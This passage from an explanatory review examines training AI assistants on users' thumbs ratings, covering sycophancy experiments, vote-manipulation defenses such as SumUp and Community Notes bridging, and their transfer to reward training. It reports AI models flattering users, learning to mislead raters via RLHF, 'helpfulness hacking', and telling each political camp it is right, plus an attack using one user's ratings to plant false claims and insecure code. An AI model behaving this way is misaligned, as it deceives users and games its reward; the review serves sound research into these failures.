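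| | Imagined quarrel, with reply style varied | Imagined quarrel, with reply attributed to a human or an AI | Real quarrel, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

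The live chat was closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. Even there, people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to reconcile, and they trusted it more. People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized. They also compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one and included no neutral chatbot, so the results combine a liking for support with a dislike of criticism.

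Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral option. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, then choose which they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

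Nearly half the participants chose one of the other two styles. But a reward model trained on these choices without information about individual users would score the flattering style highest for everyone.

### Compliments and quiet agreement

Flattery can also reduce trust. In Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved toward their opinion or stayed balanced. Moving toward people's opinions made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced their trust in it, but had the opposite effect for the neutral chatbot.

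*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also found that people easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. They trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious (a correlation of around −0.3) and more if they found it excited (about 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, too, supportive replies raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when their style was warm and human-like. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

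These results suggest that people react against gushing more than against agreement. If so, training on their thumbs feedback could remove the compliments but leave the agreement. Complaints about flattery would then fall without the advice improving.

Some users object to sycophantic agreement itself. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied online discussions of this behavior in ChatGPT. In about 9% of the discussions, users raised serious concerns, such as ChatGPT not pushing back when somebody was behaving badly, and in about 1% they described a loss of trust. Others welcomed the validation and compared it to techniques that therapists use. These figures can't show how common each view is among ChatGPT users, because most never join such discussions.

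People who notice flattery aren't always put off by it, as the defenders of GPT-4o showed. A TechRadar feature by Caddy (2026) takes its title from one user's remark: "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits".

### Learning from praise and complaints

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' messages in real conversations. One set of logs came from Chatbot Arena, and the other from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

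The praise was also a poor guide to quality. In both sets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising a model for answering something it should have refused. Praised answers tended to follow badly written requests in the Arena logs but unusually good ones in the other set, so the value of praise seems to depend on who is using the site and why.

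Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the disappointing answers in light of the users' complaints, and trained on the rewrites. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

The rewritten answers were also hard to judge. On the Arena logs, a reward model compared each one with a fresh answer that the same stronger model had written without being given the complaint. The reward model preferred the rewritten answer only 19% of the time, but 48% of the time when the researchers gave it the complaint as well.

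Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that AI judges miss the value of feedback. They took users' complaints from real conversations and asked models to improve the answers. A small model solved the user's problem 26% of the time without the complaint and 53% with it. A larger model went from 70% to 89%. When only the answer written with the complaint solved the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer in 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the larger one.

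That is a good reason to doubt AI judges, but the figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. Another model decided whether each problem had been solved, and its agreement with human reviewers was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Many complaints also reflect one person's needs. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and only afterward mention that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. A thumbs down in the pasta example would train a model to treat a good recipe as bad, without recording that the user wanted a vegan one.

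### Errors that raters miss

Training on human feedback can make these errors harder to spot. In the question-answering tests in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people misjudged whether answers were correct 42.9% of the time before the model's training and 58.5% afterward, which is worse than guessing. With a more general reward, their error rate rose less, from 40.8% to 48.2%. People also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence.

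Raters seem to rely on features they can check quickly, much as Reddit users vote on posts they haven't opened. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave credit for dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. The density also helped hide contradictions and factual errors.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Most of these studies recorded a reaction to one answer or one conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 people in the UK who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and each person talked to only one. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship.

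After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people gradually found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. They found both about equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like this warmth in the long run.

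People could grow more attached to a chatbot even while enjoying it less. They felt sadder each week about ending their conversations, and the increase was steeper with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

Flattery may lose its appeal more slowly than friendliness does. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or were in a group without one. People with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood, and they consistently rated it more helpful than the other chatbot users rated theirs. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

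That last result suggests that flattery can change what people expect from others, but the difference is small. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which users might well be in the wrong, such as ending a friendship, so the effects may be weaker in everyday use.

Other studies of long-term use had mixed results. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that satisfaction rose 11 percentage points more among active users than in a comparison group, and attachment rose 33 points more. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used chatbots for companionship tended to keep doing so, which could equally reflect a lasting need or a growing one. Older chatbots were less engaging. In the trial described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 118 people chatted seven times over three weeks with a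 bot called Mitsuku and didn't come to see it as a friend.

### Changed tastes or different raters

In everyday use, people who tire of an assistant can leave. Nam and colleagues found that programmers whose early messages were more negative were somewhat less likely to return in the following weeks, though the correlation was only 0.15. Such departures can look like a change in taste. If 30 of 100 raters dislike an assistant and half of those 30 leave, approval rises from 70% to 82% without anyone changing their mind.

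No published study appears to have tracked thumbs ratings from the same users across successive versions of an assistant. Sharma and colleagues had more than a year of Claude ratings, but they examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't distinguish users who had become more generous from new users who had always been generous. The trials by Kirk and Ibrahim followed individuals, but each person used the same version throughout and gave ratings because the researchers asked for them.

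A company could test for voter drift by having the same people rate a fixed set of old answers every few months. Because the answers would stay the same, a lasting change in the scores would have to come from the raters.

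## Which platform countermeasures work in training

A company that discovers its raters have changed still has to decide how much each rating should count. Voting sites have tried many ways of weighting votes, but researchers have tested only a few of them on models that learn from votes.

### Votes that travel along friendships

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a defense against attackers who vote with large numbers of new accounts. SumUp counts a vote only if it can travel along a chain of friendships to a trusted account, called the collector. Links near the collector can carry many votes, so that honest votes aren't blocked there, but links farther out carry only one each. If an attacker creates 1,000 accounts and makes them all friends with one another, but only three honest people have befriended any of them, about three of the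 1,000 votes get through.

The collector can also report a bad vote. SumUp then lowers the capacity of every link the vote passed through, because an attacker could easily replace a single banned account.

Tran and colleagues tested this by adding an attacker to real friendship networks from YouTube and Flickr. The attacker got about one false vote through for each link to an honest user. SumUp counted more than 90% of honest votes, as long as fewer than 1% of honest users voted. The protection is weaker if an attacker befriends the collector. In one test, an attacker held one of the collector's four links and cast 800 false votes against 400 honest ones. After the collector reported the false votes, the attacker could cast only 97 on the next item.

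The researchers then applied SumUp to nearly four years of votes on Digg, using Kevin Rose's account as the collector. It rejected more than half of the early votes on each of about 800 front-page stories. They checked 30 of these stories at random and found signs of an attack in half, most often a large share of votes from accounts created that day. The other 15 looked normal, so a low count of accepted votes is a reason to investigate a story but doesn't prove an attack.

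SumUp wouldn't have stopped the Digg Patriots, who were real people with many friends on the site. An AI company has a more basic problem because its users don't befriend one another. It might use invitations or shared workplaces in place of friendships, but this is an analogy from voting sites, and no published study appears to have tried it on an assistant.

### Influence that raters have to earn

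*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes the influence limiter, which doesn't need friendships. It gives every new account almost no influence and lets the account earn more when its ratings improve predictions. Suppose a site predicts how much Ana will like a film. Ben's rating changes that prediction, and Ana later rates the film herself. Ben gains influence over later predictions if his rating moved the prediction closer to Ana's rating, and loses influence if it moved the prediction away.

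Each new account gets an allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand and c is the total harm it will accept. The harm an account can do with its next rating is at most the good it has already done plus this allowance. With c = 10 and n = 1,000, the allowance is 0.01, so an account that has improved predictions by 3 points can then do at most 3.01 points of harm. Its net harm never exceeds 0.01 points, and a thousand such accounts can do at most 10 points of net harm in total.

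However, the site also discards much of the information in honest newcomers' ratings. The loss from each newcomer grows with the logarithm of n/c, so preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, with c still at 10, makes it about 2.5 times as large. Resnick and Sami proved that any method with this guarantee loses a similar amount of information, because a well-informed rater looks like a lucky guesser until they have rated many items. Protection against an unlimited number of fake accounts would require ignoring every rater.

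An AI company could adapt the method by having experts review a sample of answers, then giving more weight to users whose thumbs matched the experts' verdicts. Nobody appears to have tested this either, and users may rate too few answers for it to work. Most of the Google programmers in Nam and colleagues' study rated so few that they would have gained almost no influence. The guarantee also covers only prediction errors on individual items, whereas a model may apply what it learns from one rating to many later answers.

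### Learning from ratings that may be false

Other methods make the training itself less sensitive to false ratings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) lists several, such as discarding labels that look unreliable and giving less weight to ones that a reward model can't predict. The second method could discount the most useful rating, because an expert who disagrees with the crowd is also hard to predict. It would also give full weight to gameable users who always reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble, since their ratings are easy to predict.

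*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) assumes that an attacker can reverse some of the choices people make between two options, up to a fixed number. Its method weights each comparison by how uncertain its estimate is. The paper proves a limit on the losses, with one part for ordinary learning and another for the reversed choices. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighting reduced total losses. However, the proof assumes a much simpler kind of reward than a language model's, and it covers choices between pairs, not thumbs ratings of single responses.

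A company that retrains its model often should also expect attackers to watch the model and change their tactics. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates the most damage such attackers could do, but so far only for estimates of averages and for simple classifiers. Averages are easy to protect. If 60% of honest ratings are positive and 1% of all ratings come from attackers who always press thumbs up, measured approval rises only to 60.4%.

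A language model learns far more from ratings than a single average, though, and attackers who supply 1% of all ratings might supply every rating on an obscure subject. Hillel and colleagues used one user's ratings to plant false claims in a model, including false financial news, and used the same method to steer a model toward insecure code. Checking that each account belongs to a different person wouldn't prevent an attack that needs only one user.

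Sincere users can exaggerate too. Someone who wants slightly shorter answers might press thumbs down on every long one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies training methods in which misreporting a preference doesn't bring the model closer to what the person wants. It assumes that the raters represent the population the model serves, which is doubtful for users who give thumbs feedback.

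### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking tries to prevent one like-minded group from deciding the result. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which began as a pilot in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system predicts each rating as

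predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's generosity, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term, f_u × f_n, measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's.

The system estimates all these values from the votes alone, choosing ones that predict the ratings well while staying close to zero. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) lists the penalties for moving away from zero as 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoints. Because the viewpoint penalty is smaller, the system explains votes by viewpoint where it can and attributes only the rest to the note's helpfulness, i_n. X shows a note to everyone if its i_n reaches 0.40.

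Each rater's viewpoint is a single number, whose sign places the rater in one of two "camps" (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026). *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) says that in practice this number usually reflects political orientation. Adding more dimensions might lead the system to reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humor.

### Two notes with fifty ratings each

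In a made-up example, two notes get 50 ratings each. All 40 raters from one camp find the first note helpful, but only 2 of the 10 from the other camp do. Twenty of the 25 raters from each camp find the second note helpful. The first note ranks higher by overall share of helpful ratings, 84% to 80%.

Suppose the camps' viewpoints are fixed at −0.5 and +0.5, and μ + i_u is fixed at 0.3 for every rater. Scoring a note then amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The note's score is the line's height at viewpoint zero, minus 0.3. The first note's line runs from 1.0 down to 0.2, so its height at zero is 0.6 and the note's score is 0.30. The second note's line is flat at 0.8, so its score is 0.50.

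The penalty then lowers these scores. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that pull a note's score toward zero. The second note's score drops to 0.50 × 50 ÷ 59 = 0.42, which is still high enough for X to show it. With only 20 ratings of the same quality, it would score 0.34, and X wouldn't show it until it had 36.

Even without the penalty, a note in this example needs an average approval of 70% across the two camps, with each camp counting equally. A note that everyone in one camp supports therefore still needs approval from at least 40% of the other camp.

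### Good notes, but few and late

Some evidence suggests that the notes X shows are accurate and useful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared on a misleading post. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, but other researchers did these studies.

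Most notes never appear, however. Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, and only 7.9% had helpful status. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the research organization ISD, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, although most people see a post in its first hours. ISD also suspects that the system can't deal with controversial subjects without losing the broad trust it depends on.

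The shortage is partly due to caution about small numbers of ratings. *Needs More Ratings* examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every other core test and found that 34% were waiting only for more ratings of the same quality.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated votes, so they knew which notes were really helpful. When each of 2,000 raters rated every note, the system missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistically sparse ratings, it missed more than 40%. When about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, every note the system published was unhelpful. The system normally removes raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus, but these raters had changed the consensus.

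A coordinated group can also fake the history of disagreement that the formula relies on. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with the core formula alone. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% could cross the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated votes. The real system has further safeguards, and X added another after the study. X now recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it requested, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. This makes an attack harder because attackers can't choose which notes they are asked to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts if X asked a random 1% of raters.

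An AI company could copy this last safeguard fairly easily by asking randomly chosen users to rate answers and comparing their ratings with the thumbs that people give unprompted. A large difference would be a reason to leave the unprompted thumbs out of training. This analogy is also untested.

### Training a model on bridged votes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using the bridging score as a training reward. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, combine the predictions into a helpfulness score, and reward the writing model for raising that score. They warn that the writing model might learn "helpfulness hacking", producing notes that persuade people on both sides but aren't accurate, or settle on a bland, inoffensive style.

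X has since applied a related idea in its AI note writer, which uses a standard Grok model and a second version trained on Community Notes data about what people found helpful. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

The training may explain only part of the system's success. Other models choose which posts to write about, reject weak drafts and delete notes that get poor early ratings, and Miller and colleagues evaluated the whole system together. They also don't say whether the training reward was the bridging score itself. Because the same community judges the results, success shows that raters like the notes but doesn't establish that they are true.

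Another AI writer searched the web and X before writing its notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters with different political views all rated the AI notes more favorably, and their tags suggest they found the language more neutral and the sources better. Good research may therefore explain much of the approval that X's writer earns.

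Researchers have also tried to balance groups in more general reward models. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) weighted training data to represent cultural groups in seven countries and improved results for minority groups by up to 7 points. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared ways of combining rewards from different countries, using a small Gemma model and answers to opinion surveys. Both used research datasets with groups known in advance, not thumbs feedback from a live product.

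Thumbs would be much harder to use than note ratings, because most of an assistant's answers have only one reader, whereas the notes in Selvam and colleagues' data averaged about 69 ratings each. A developer would have to rely on a model's predictions of how other users would have voted.

The score also works less well as a reward, because training has no 0.40 threshold. Under the example's formula, an answer liked by 100% of one camp and 20% of the other scores 0.30, while one liked by 55% of each scores 0.25. Both are below 0.40, but training would still favor the divisive answer. Rewarding the lower of the two camps' approval rates would avoid this.

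Neither version removes flattery, because bridging only discounts approval that depends on viewpoint, and people of every political persuasion may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant.

### How the countermeasures compare

| Countermeasure | Platform result | Use in training | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes limited by friendships | About one false vote per link to an honest user | No known use | Simulation for platforms, analogy for assistants |
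| Earned influence | A guaranteed limit on damage, but much lost information | No known use | Proof for recommendations, analogy for assistants |
| Robust reward learning | None (a training method) | Mostly simplified problems | Proofs and small experiments |
| Bridging | Accurate notes, but few and late | X's AI note writer | Live use, with the effect of training unclear |
| Identity and purchase checks | Costlier fake votes, but paid reviewers still passed | Possible through user accounts | No test of the effect on a trained model |
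| Hidden tallies | Fewer dislike attacks on YouTube | None needed, since thumbs are private | No remaining use |
| Style correction | Large changes in Arena's rankings | Reward models built to resist length bias | Tested on rankings, little evidence for thumbs |
| Slower signals | Surveys helped YouTube identify regretted viewing | Simulated shoppers; Cursor also tracks lasting edits | Good simulation, unclear effect in live training |
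| Limits set by other rewards | YouTube's evaluators can overrule satisfaction | Meta's heart weights, GPT-5's sycophancy score | Live tests, the best evidence here |
| Staff veto | Editors kept fluff off Hacker News | Testers had doubts about ChatGPT's April 2025 update | One case, in which OpenAI overruled them |
| Monitoring and rollback | Removing false votes leaves their influence on others | OpenAI's rollback, Cursor's corrected rewards | Real incidents, no controlled test |

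An AI company gains nothing from hiding tallies, because its users never see other people's thumbs anyway. But this privacy also means that outsiders can't check the thumbs the way they can check ratings on X. X publishes its code and its ratings after 48 hours, which let Selvam and colleagues find a weakness and help fix it.

Style correction is less reliable in training. Arena can apply it to a finished ranking, but a model trained with it may learn other habits that still earn approval, such as quietly agreeing with users.

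### When every user gets a different answer

Everyone on a voting site rates the same item, but an assistant can win approval from both conservatives and liberals by telling each user that their side is right. A bridging system that compared only the model's overall approval in each camp would count this as agreement, even though neither user would have approved of the other's answer.

Slower signals, such as follow-up surveys, have the same weakness because they also rely on the person who received the answer. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a false belief may still be grateful a month later. Discounting votes from people who often vote together, as Digg did, wouldn't help either.

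Staff may not see the harmful answers either if the model gives them only to people whose saved notes contain a certain trait, because a tester's new account has no such notes. OpenAI found that memory made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI planned to let some users volunteer for "alpha" tests of new versions. That would bring in more varied account histories, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts.

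The most direct remedy is to have a panel of strangers, paid or randomly chosen, check the advice an assistant gives users in private. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they compared models' verdicts on quarrels with those of Reddit users. The company would need users' permission to share their conversations, and the panel would lack some of the context that made an answer helpful.

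### Other rewards and earlier versions

Giving other rewards more weight than thumbs is the best-supported countermeasure, because Meta and OpenAI have measured the results with real users. But another reward can counter only the harm it detects, and the judge in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation missed the subtler manipulation. An average score can also hide harm to a small group.

Rollback works better for an assistant than for a voting site because restoring an earlier version of the model also removes the effects of later ratings. This helps only if the earlier version is sound, and OpenAI's wasn't entirely. A company could keep an up-to-date version that has never been trained on thumbs feedback. That version would be a cleaner fallback. Like Meta's version with no weight on hearts, it would also show what the feedback had changed.
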